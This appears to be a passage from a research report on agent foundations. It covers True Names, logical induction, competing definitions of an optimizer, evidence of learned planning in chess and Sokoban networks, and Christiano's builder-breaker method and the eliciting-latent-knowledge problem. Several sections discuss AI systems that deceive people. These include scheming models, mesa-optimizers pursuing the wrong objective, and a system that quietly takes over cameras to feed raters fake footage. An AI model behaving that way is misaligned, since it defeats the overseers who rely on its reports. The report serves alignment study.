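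His main evidence that True Names exist is mutual information, which kept the message safe where zero correlation had failed. A commenter objected that real systems never reach exactly zero mutual information, because some tiny influence always remains. Wentworth replied in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* that Goodhart's law is about generalization and not about approximation. Suppose a proxy û is always within ε of the true value u. If x̂ is the option that scores best on the proxy and x* is the truly best option, then

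$$u(\hat x)\ \ge\ \hat u(\hat x)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat u(x^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ u(x^*)-2\varepsilon$$

If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every plan, choosing the plan with the highest rating loses at most 2ε compared with choosing the best plan. A proxy is dangerous when it is accurate for almost every plan but badly wrong for at least one. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary plans, each worth between 0 and 10 and rated within 1 point of its value, plus one deceptive plan that is worth −100 but rated 12. The average error is at most about 1.1. A random choice will almost never select the deceptive plan, but choosing the highest-rated plan always will, because no ordinary plan is rated above 11.

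The same reasoning rescues mutual information from the objection. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, an eavesdropper who receives I bits of information about a message can improve her chance of guessing it by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,I}$$

If I is 0.0001 bits, the improvement is at most 0.6 percentage points. Correlation offers no such guarantee, even when it is exactly zero.

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes solve such problems without theory. Competition and reputation led manufacturers to make good nails long before economists had a mathematical account of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines each message with a random key of the same length, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But he answers that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, and that with a powerful AI they might not discover a mistake until it was too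 late.

The later history of the one-time pad supports Wentworth's argument and also shows its limits. The proof that the pad is secure assumes that nobody uses a key twice. In the 1940s, Soviet offices reused some of their keys, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. As Wentworth would expect, the proof had identified exactly which condition mattered, but it didn't protect anyone who broke that condition. Similarly, a radio link with zero mutual information can still leak information through the power supply if the designers left that out of their model. An exact definition leaves the match between the formula and the world as the weak point, and a strong optimizer would look for flaws there.

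Wentworth partly allows for this. He says that the real test of a True Name is to show, "both empirically and mathematically", that systems fitting the definition have the properties people expect of the concept. His argument also depends partly on applications, because he starts from an alignment plan and asks what its concepts would have to survive. The resulting constraint is unusually general, since it applies to any concept that a powerful system will optimize for or that people will use to inspect such a system. It is much weaker for a concept that only has to make an argument clear.

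### How such theory could make AI safer

Defenders of this research have given several accounts of how it would help, and critics have often attacked one account while the defenders had another in mind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four of these accounts. "Highly reliable agent designs" was another name for MIRI's agenda.

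| Argument | What the research would provide | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding of possible failures | The topics bear on safety, and the work doesn't speed up dangerous AI too much |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agents, perhaps without an exact theory | Clearer thinking is enough to help developers, and other research won't supply it |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced system | Such a theory exists, and developers can and will build with it |
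| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any agent will behave | Such a theory exists and covers systems that nobody designed with it in mind |

Precise specification needs only one advanced system that people understand, built by whatever method its builders choose, whereas prediction has to work for whatever systems developers happen to train. Demski has said he expects people to be able to build agents from the ground up one day. Wentworth is working towards prediction, by which he means something like the way statistical mechanics predicts the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule.

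The three more ambitious arguments are also meant to show that this research should be the top priority, so they depend on the premise that work on present machine learning won't be enough. The argument from incidental utility doesn't depend on that premise, but it gives no reason to prefer this research to anything else.

Rohin Shah objects mainly because he expects theories of rationality to remain imprecise. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it, and imprecise otherwise. They suggest that economics may include a precise theory, to the extent that it has succeeded in working up from individual preferences through markets to inflation and recessions. If Shah is right, deconfusion will not help much, because a long chain of reasoning separates a clearer idea of agency from a safe machine. If a chain has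 five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain holds about a third of the time.

Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted in 2017 that even a precise theory would be usable. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, and to Solomonoff induction, the prediction method it relies on. Both resemble what MIRI was trying to produce, but, as Rice and Manheim quote him, they "don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems". He also thought that axiomatic descriptions of good reasoning might be too demanding to apply in practice.

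Since then, a possible application has appeared, though it benefits performance rather than safety. In 2025, the computer scientist Peter Bloem reported that models learn real text better after first training on the output of random computations, an idea related to Solomonoff induction.

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had partly answered Dewey's worry about cost. He expected any technique that a safe AI could really use to have a simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and the complicated mathematics around it to be left out of the AI. Soares answered that the research should improve people's general understanding, and so help with many known failures at once and probably with unknown ones. Dewey's criticism is therefore strong against precise specification but much weaker against deconfusion, which most MIRI staff were defending.

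But deconfusion is the hardest of the four to check. In a 2018 update, MIRI admitted that outsiders would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. It also announced that it would keep most results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. It feared that a theory of how to aim optimization might also help people build more powerful AI, much as probability theory contributed to modern image recognition. The decision theorist Wei Dai has said that he gave up research in the field for a similar reason. The fear may have been reasonable, but secrecy removed most of the evidence that outsiders could have used to judge whether MIRI was becoming less confused.

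### Logical induction

One of MIRI's published results shows what the approach can achieve. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what she believes, so she must give every theorem probability 1, however long its proof. Mathematics already settles whether the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of π is a 7, so under the theory the probability that it is must be 0 or 1. But a sensible person who hasn't computed the digit would say one in ten.

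In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a criterion for reasonable probabilities in such cases. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that day. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders may use any strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out, provided their orders change smoothly with the prices. A trader's worth on a given day is the value of its cash and shares, judged by every assignment of true and false that the proofs so far still allow. The market satisfies the criterion if no trader can achieve both

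$$\text{worth}\ \ge\ -c\ \ \text{always, for some fixed } c,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{worth}\ \text{unbounded above}$$

In other words, nobody can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for shares in statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7". As far as anyone can tell, a tenth of the digits are 7s and no fast program can predict which. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects 20 cents every time and pays out a dollar one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share. If she keeps her stakes small compared with her funds, her possible loss is limited and her winnings grow forever. The criterion rules this out, so the price must eventually approach 10 cents.

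Garrabrant and his colleagues also showed that a program can satisfy the criterion. Each day it adds another trader to its list, limits how much each may lose, and finds prices at which all the traders together cannot gain, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders change smoothly as prices change.

The criterion implies many properties that the researchers didn't have to assume. Over time, the prices settle into ordinary, consistent probabilities. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the market learns to give them high prices long before it has their proofs. It also learns to trust its own future prices. The criterion therefore comes close to passing Wentworth's test for a definition that isn't ad hoc, since one natural requirement yields many desired properties. But the criterion doesn't determine a unique set of prices, because two markets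 can both satisfy it and disagree for a very long time.

Logical induction builds on the familiar idea that an agent should not be exploitable. The expected utility theorem that Omohundro relied on protects an agent against every possible exploiter. Logical induction only requires protection against exploiters with limited computing power, which allows the agent to be uncertain about mathematics.

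The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to run on any real problem, and its guarantees come with no bound on how long one would have to wait for them to hold. MIRI said that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction and aren't supposed to. MIRI was excited to have a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, because a few years earlier nobody could write one down, even in principle.

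Since then, logical induction has mostly been used in further theory. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices, with competing hypotheses that bid for the right to recommend an action. Work on heuristic arguments, which estimate mathematical quantities without proof, addresses a related problem. The result also improved outsiders' opinion of MIRI. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite serious doubts about its research. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

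Logical induction is good evidence that researchers can start from a puzzle, without choosing an application, and reach a definition that is far from arbitrary. Nobody has used it to make an AI system safer, so it does not yet support the later steps in Rice and Manheim's arguments.

### Whether there is an exact theory to find

Much of this work is based on the assumption that reasoning and agency have a simple, exact theory, like the one physicists have for momentum. Richard Ngo called this assumption "realism about rationality" and doubted it. Biologists use the concept of fitness all the time, but no short equation gives a particular animal's fitness, and agency may be more like fitness than momentum.

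A reader defended the assumption with a story about two groups trying to explain how the planets move. The first insists on a simple rule and tries circles, while the second expects only approximations with endless exceptions. The circles are wrong, but the people who eventually succeed will be following the first group's approach. In a reply that a commenter quotes under *Agent foundations*, Ngo accepts the story for planets but asks the reader to imagine the two groups studying what makes people happy, or which new companies succeed. On those questions, the second group can make progress by experiment, while the first might write ever more elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

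Planetary astronomy needed both theorists and observers. Johannes Kepler gave up one of his best circular models of Mars's orbit because it disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by about a quarter of the Moon's width in the sky. He kept looking for a better model because he believed the planets followed a simple rule.

Altair prefers to compare agent foundations with the theory of computation. In *Agent foundations*, he argues that computation is the same whether it happens in silicon or in a brain, so once people had the right definition, they no longer needed to consult the physical world. He expects agency to work the same way. He adds that in 1936 Alan Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers, rather than doing mathematics for its own sake.

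Turing's paper doesn't support that last claim. The application named in its title, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, is a problem in logic. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given logical statement is provable. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing needed a definition broad enough to include every possible procedure, and he based it on how human computers worked with pencil and paper.

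In this report's terms, Turing's definition had an application from the start, because an argument depended on it. People came to trust the result partly because Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion shortly before with a very different definition, and the two definitions turned out to be equivalent. Turing's careful account of what a person does when calculating also convinced Kurt Gödel, who had not accepted Church's proposal. Agent foundations has no such agreement between independent definitions of an agent.

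The commenter who quotes Ngo objects that such examples are selected, because people remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. He also cites Conor Leahy, who points out that some subjects, such as computation, turn out to have a single correct formal treatment, while others may have none. Another commenter, aysja, replies that most experiments are forgotten too. She thinks the successes of abstract thinking, from Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity to information theory, are valuable enough to justify many failures. That is a fair defence of funding some of this work, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular theory of agency is one of the successes.

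Altair says he can't usefully experiment on today's models, because they don't yet show the kind of agency he wants to understand. His critic answers that humans and current models are at least partly agents. If a theory doesn't help explain either, the critic argues, there is little reason to be confident that it will apply to the first very powerful systems, which may be just as messy.

Theory-led research could still succeed if Ngo is right. Charles Darwin's prose cleared up much of the confusion about how species arise, decades before anyone worked out the mathematics of natural selection. Demski has said that he doesn't believe in a true rationality "out there in the world", and that he works on agent foundations because he is still confused after accepting that. The deconfusion argument doesn't depend on an exact theory, but the argument from precise specification and Wentworth's argument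 do, since a definition that must withstand heavy optimization has to be exact or very nearly so.

### The programme after MIRI's turn to policy

In 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had also made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger, so an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI seemed more achievable. Yudkowsky and Soares also felt that their past research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue. MIRI's agent foundations team left the organization later that year.

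This admission is important because it came from the people who had argued hardest for the approach. It is weaker evidence in the dispute over applications, since MIRI was about as pessimistic about everyone else's alignment research. Its complaint was that time was running out, not that its researchers should have started with concrete applications.

Others have carried on. Altair, who leads a small research group called Dovetail, hopes the field will one day have as many people as nuclear physics had when its researchers got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try. In 2025, researchers held an agent foundations workshop at Carnegie Mellon University. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a draft from June 2026, gives a less hopeful assessment. It says that none of the field's progress makes the goal feel any closer, and that researchers fail and give up without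 anyone having shown that the goal is impossible in principle. The draft proposes trying to prove the impossibility, on the grounds that the attempt would either settle the matter or reveal unexplored directions.

### When proofs become cheap

Much of the work in this kind of research has been proving theorems, which may soon take little human effort. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. Nobody outside the company has verified the full set, so we don't yet know how many are correct. But if a good part of them hold up, a theorist with a clear conjecture will soon be able to leave the proof to an AI model.

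The history of these definitions suggests that choosing what to define will not get easier as quickly as proving theorems will, though nobody has measured this. A machine could have proved any number of correct theorems about squared correlation without stopping Bell's messages from leaking. The 2001 definition of causation supported sound proofs about how hard causes are to compute, but it counted loading a gun that was never fired as a cause of death. In each case, people found the fault by comparing the formula with a situation that someone cared about.

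If proofs took little effort, they would still help with part of the choice of definition. A researcher could check whether her requirements contradict one another, or whether only one formula satisfies them. She could also ask for the strangest system that her definition of an agent includes, and get an answer the same day. Wentworth and *Math That Clicks* recommend these checks, which can currently take months. She would still have to decide whether to revise the definition or accept that the strange system is an agent, and for that she needs either a firm intuition or a use for the concept.

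## Counterexamples that changed the definition of an optimizer

Researchers have had to make that decision several times about the word "optimizer". In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a formula for how much optimization a process performs. Ten years later, two counterexamples, a bottle cap and a liver, cast doubt on the formula. The two main repairs proposed since then classify trees, habits and rolling balls differently.

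### Optimization power

Yudkowsky started from the idea that a mind steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he measured the steering by the size of the target it hits. One counts the outcomes that the mind would rank at least as high as the actual one, and compares that number with all the outcomes that were possible:

$$\text{optimization power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

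If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the actual one is among the best 4, the ratio is 256, so the optimization power is 8 bits. Reaching the single best outcome would give 10 bits.

The formula needs a baseline. *How to measure optimisation power*, an early response, asks what it means to say that a solution would take a million random tries. Suppose the system in the example, left alone, would have ended up in one of those four outcomes half the time. Reaching one of them is then worth 1 bit instead of 8. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such formulas, makes the baseline explicit as a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if nobody acted or if someone took a default action.

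Yudkowsky also saw that an unlikely outcome isn't enough to make something an optimizer. If a coin lands heads thirty times in a row, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization for anyone who prefers heads. But if the coin always lands heads, that fact describes its behavior without attributing a preference to the coin. He therefore required that calling something an optimizer shorten the description of what it does, and that there be no better description that avoids the idea. He accepted that this makes the answer depend on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts and might never need to mention its goals.

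### The bottle cap and the liver

That dependence makes the definition unusable for the purpose Daniel Filan had in mind in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). He worried that developers might train a controller (a network that picks actions) without noticing that it had learned to optimize for something of its own. He wanted a definition that someone could check against the controller's code before running it. Yudkowsky's extra condition doesn't help, because anyone with the code can compute what the controller will do, and so always has a description that doesn't mention goals.

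Without the condition, a system counts as optimizing a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan offered two counterexamples. The first, which he credited to Abram Demski, is a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. If each of 100 water molecules would be equally likely to end up inside or outside the bottle without the lid, then keeping them all inside counts as 100 bits of optimization. But the lid is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

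Filan admitted that the lid was not a very strong counterexample, because Yudkowsky's condition excludes it. "A rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than any that mentions a goal. He was uneasy about relying on this condition, since a system that falls short of its goal in complicated but predictable ways should surely still count as an optimizer. His other example was his own liver, which has no simple description of that kind. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Under the formula, the liver is therefore optimizing his bank balance, which he thought was plainly wrong.

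Readers suggested repairs to the definition. One pointed out that the lid and the liver are both products of an optimizer, either evolution or a designer, and proposed that the formula identifies things "downstream" of one. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, because without the crust there would be no Holiday Inns. Another reader required an optimizer to sense the state of something, to have at least two options, and to connect the two in a way that tends to raise a score. This handles both cases, because the lid senses nothing and the liver senses blood but not bank balances. The reader conceded that the requirement might still include bubbles in boiling water if someone describes a bubble as having the option to move another way.

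### Search inside the system

Filan had no definition of his own, but he thought a good one would refer to the algorithm inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) does this by defining an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Bottle caps and livers don't count as optimizers under this definition because they don't run a search. The paper uses the bottle cap to show that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, regardless of how it behaves.

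Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible settings of a network for ones that score well. The network it finds usually isn't an optimizer. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors because training selected it for that, and it generally doesn't search for anything. But training may find a network that does search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer.

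The distinction matters to them because a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one that developers trained it on. In their example, developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour in those mazes would be the same either way. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would competently go to the wrong place. Shah's construction also showed that one can assign an objective to anything based on its behaviour alone, but for a bottle cap that objective is only to behave like a bottle cap.

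This repair gives Filan something he could in principle find in the code, but it has a weak point. Hubinger and colleagues ultimately fear a system that pushes consistently towards an unsafe outcome, and they assume that internal search is enough to produce such consistency. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

### Goals that consist of habits

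In December 2019, Matthew Barnett argued that the definition was too narrow. People are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the training process, but most of what they do involves no explicit search. He also described a simple network in a maze of keys and locked chests. Training rewards it for opening chests, and it learns to move towards the nearest key. It does not look up plans or compare outcomes. In a maze with plenty of keys and few chests, it could keep collecting keys it has no use for. As with the red doors, the learned aim differs from the trained one, but the network is not an optimizer under the 2019 definition.

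Demski had drawn a related distinction that summer between selection and control. In selection, a process generates many candidates and keeps the best. In control, a system has one chance to act and has to steer as it goes, like a thermostat. A definition based on search covers selection well but leaves out many control systems.

Carlsmith makes the point about goals in general in his report *Scheming AIs*. He contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where one part of the system holds the goal and the rest pursues it, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires. People are somewhere in between. Someone may not want a biscuit until she walks past the jar. An experienced bond trader relies on rules of thumb that often work better than reasoning explicitly about each trade, but they would work badly in another market.

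Messy goals are hard to separate from abilities. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to donate the wages to an animal charity, while the other enjoys the work. The first will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion gets in the way. Carlsmith thinks messy goals are compatible with the usual worries about AI, since people have messy goals and still seek power.

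Carlsmith tentatively suggests that scheming requires a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than other failures do. A scheming model behaves well in training because it has calculated that this will bring it power later, so it has to reason explicitly about means and ends, and later abandon its good behaviour. If he is right, a definition based on search may be about right for someone who worries about scheming, even though it is too narrow for someone who worries about Barnett's key collector.

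### A small target and a wide basin

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead looks at the whole system, including whatever is being changed. In Flint's sense, an optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it along the way. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

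One of the essay's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeating the step

$$x\ \leftarrow\ x-0.001\times 4x\,(x^2-2)$$

The value of x starts at 1, moves to 1.004, and then gradually rises to 1.414. If someone pauses the program and changes x to 3, x still returns to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

The basin is smaller than Flint describes, which is every number the computer can store. If someone changes x to −1, the program settles on −1.414. Changing x to 100 makes the next value about −3,899, and each step overshoots further until the program fails. These cases don't refute the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge.

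Under this definition, the bottle's lid does not count as an optimizer. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. A ball in a valley counts because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again after a push. A tree is a more impressive example, because it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and many trees sprout again after someone cuts through the trunk.

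Flint rejects the question of whether the liver does the optimizing, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. In Flint's view, a person trying to make money and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

Optimization then becomes a matter of degree. Flint imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. Without the robot, a barrier across the slope will stop the ball, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The system with the robot therefore withstands more kinds of disturbance. It also has new weaknesses, since changing a few memory cells could disable the robot or reverse its goal.

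Applied to the cases so far, the three tests give the following verdicts. The first column leaves out Yudkowsky's extra condition.

| Case | Produces an unlikely outcome | Searches against an explicit objective | Returns to a small target when disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on a bottle | yes | no | no |
| Liver, if the outcome is a bank balance | yes | no | no answer for a part |
| Ball in a valley | yes | no | yes, weakly |
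| Growing tree | yes | no | yes |
| Network that heads for the nearest key | yes | no | yes, together with its maze |
| AlphaGo | yes | yes | yes, together with a board and a weaker opponent |
| Program that finds a minimum by algebra | yes | no | no |

The last row comes from a reader's objection to Flint. A program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving the equation for where the slope is zero. It never improves an estimate, so there is nothing for it to return to after a disturbance, yet most people would say it optimizes. Flint's definition also doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target has to be.

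Many people will object to calling the ball an optimizer. The wiki page *Defining optimization* accepts that even very simple systems of this kind are optimizers, and suggests that the interesting ones are those we call agents. That is consistent, but it relies on a second definition, of an agent, to separate the interesting optimizers from the rest.

### Planning in trained networks

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could describe networks whose designers had built in search, but they had no clear example of a network that had learned to plan. Researchers have since looked for one in board games and puzzles, where they know what a plan would look like.

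In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine uses ordinary software to search through moves. They removed this search and kept only the network, which processes a position once and outputs a move. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the site Lichess.

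The researchers kept 22,500 of 900,000 chess puzzles, choosing those that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not, because they judged these most likely to require thinking ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps separate internal values for each square. If it plans the rook move, the values for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece has moved there yet.

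To test this, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle that altered the best move, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the resulting internal values for one square into a run on the original board. Replacing the values for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) in the tenth of the network's fifteen layers was enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, apart from that one, the square of the first move and the altered square, would on average have lowered it only to about 37%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a network with random settings.

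This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, at least in puzzles chosen for the purpose. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, and they note that they did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search. Their result therefore doesn't show that the network meets the 2019 definition. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The algorithm is not the behavior* that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network, so finding an algorithm in a network doesn't guarantee that it determines the output.

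The evidence from Sokoban is closer to the definition. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks that played it learned by trial and error, and their designers gave them no model of the game or planning procedure.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a new definition of planning, because earlier definitions assumed that a system has an explicit model of its world. Under the new definition, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal values of a network that played a box-pushing puzzle. The classifiers predicted whether the player would later push a box off each square,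 and in which direction. They did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths from both ends, and it replaced an appealing route with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. Changing the internal plan also changed what the network did.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network's internal state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of these hold the plan. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that the box or player will move right from there. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.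 Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds paths outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another route. If two routes remain, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during those pauses.

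Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. It clearly meets the search part of the definition, since it generates routes, discards some and chooses among the rest. Whether it has an explicit objective is less clear. Training penalized the network slightly for every step, and it generally prefers short routes, as expected. But the numbers in the plan channels don't record a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because it extends paths a few squares at a time and short ones connect first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network represents where the targets are, but part of its goal, the preference for short routes, exists only in the way it computes, which is closer to Carlsmith's messy kind of goal.

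By Flint's definition, the network and its puzzle form an optimizing system because they tend to reach the few arrangements in which every box is on a target. The same would be true of a player who followed habits and succeeded as often, so nobody would have needed to look inside the network to apply the definition. Flint's definition does not apply to the chess network on its own, because that network processes a position once and cannot recover when someone alters its internal values.

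### Whether intuition was enough

Hubinger and colleagues use the bottle cap only to illustrate their argument about the dangers of AI. Filan began his post with an application, checking a controller's code for hidden optimizers, but he relied on intuition to judge the bottle cap and liver examples. His readers mostly shared that intuition, which was enough to show that the definition needed to require more than an unlikely outcome.

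The application would have led to the same conclusion, though more slowly. Any working part of a program makes some result much more likely than it would be otherwise, so a tool based on the bare formula would flag nearly everything in the code, even a routine that sorts names alphabetically. Nobody could use such a tool to find the one dangerous part.

Requiring senses and options, internal search, or a return after disturbance would each exclude the lid, so intuition did not decide between these repairs. Filan's application favours internal search, because he wanted to judge one component before anyone ran it, and Flint's definition does not classify components. Barnett's objection also came from an application. His key collector matters because it shows the failure that Hubinger and colleagues set out to describe, whether or not anyone feels that it is "really" optimizing. *Applications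 for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* makes the same complaint about the 2019 definition.

The breadth of Flint's definition is a problem for similar reasons. One critic observed that it counts epidemics and runaway global warming as optimizing systems. That use of the word isn't absurd, and someone studying order in nature might welcome it. But these dangers call for very different remedies than a misdirected AI does, so a researcher deciding what to do about AI needs a narrower category. The critic suggested also requiring learning, meaning the ability to reach a goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one the system is in.

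In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet found a definition that would let people tell from a controller's workings whether it was an optimizer. The Sokoban research probably comes closest to an example, and it shows how far off a general test is. The researchers knew in advance what a plan in Sokoban looks like and inspected every channel by hand, yet they could not interpret 21 of the 96. The planner they found pushes boxes and has no notion of its developers or of being switched off. Internal search was therefore not sufficient for danger in this case, and anyone who wants to use the 2019 definition as a warning sign will have to add an account of what the search is about.

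## Building proposals and looking for the case that breaks them

Just as Filan used a bottle cap to test a definition, a researcher can test a plan for aligning AI by imagining a situation in which developers follow the plan and it still fails. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), has organized much of his research around imagining such failures. He starts from an application, a training method that developers could use, and clarifies a concept only when he needs it to judge the method.

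In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between proposing a way to train an AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which the resulting AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he fixes the method or looks for a different one. If he doesn't, he fills in more details of the method, which makes failures easier to spot. The method also has to be competitive, so it must cost little more than training an AI without safeguards.

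One of his examples is a system that learns to predict what cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system takes the actions that lead to the best-rated one. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and makes them show pleasant fake footage, which people rate above video of any real future. Christiano didn't know if or when this would happen, but the story contradicted nothing he knew, which was enough reason for him to look for a better method.

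Some stories fail because they describe something impossible. One method trains an AI to use only models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined that the most accurate model might simulate the world atom by atom, without any concepts that people use. He then noticed that a computer can't run such a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. A weaker version of the story survived, in which the AI's model is merely unfamiliar to people.

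He insisted on a method that works even in the worst case because thinking of a failure story is usually faster than running an experiment, he can use simple, extreme cases, and he doesn't have to guess what future AI will be like. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. If every method failed, he would try to combine the failures into a general account of why alignment is impossible, which he would also count as a success. He argued that modern cryptography began similarly, with stories about how someone might learn part of a secret, and that exact definitions of security came later.

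### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies this method to an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they like best. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

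To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so in some sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The problem, known as ELK after the report's title, is how to get that knowledge out. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on cases that people can judge easily and hope that it stays accurate on harder ones.

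But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One, which the report calls the direct translator, finds the internal values that represent the diamond and reports what they imply. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The following cases show where they differ.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
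|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief covers the lens with a photograph, which slips | the diamond, then the edge of the photograph | no | no |
| A thief tampers with the camera flawlessly | the diamond | no | yes |

Only the last case separates them, and developers can't train on it because the people labelling the videos would give the wrong answer. If the labellers make mistakes on other cases too, training will favour the human simulator, which copies their mistakes.

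### Proposals and counterexamples

The report presents the search for a solution as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where the method would produce a bad reporter. To keep the cases simple, the report usually assumes that both the predictor and people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others.

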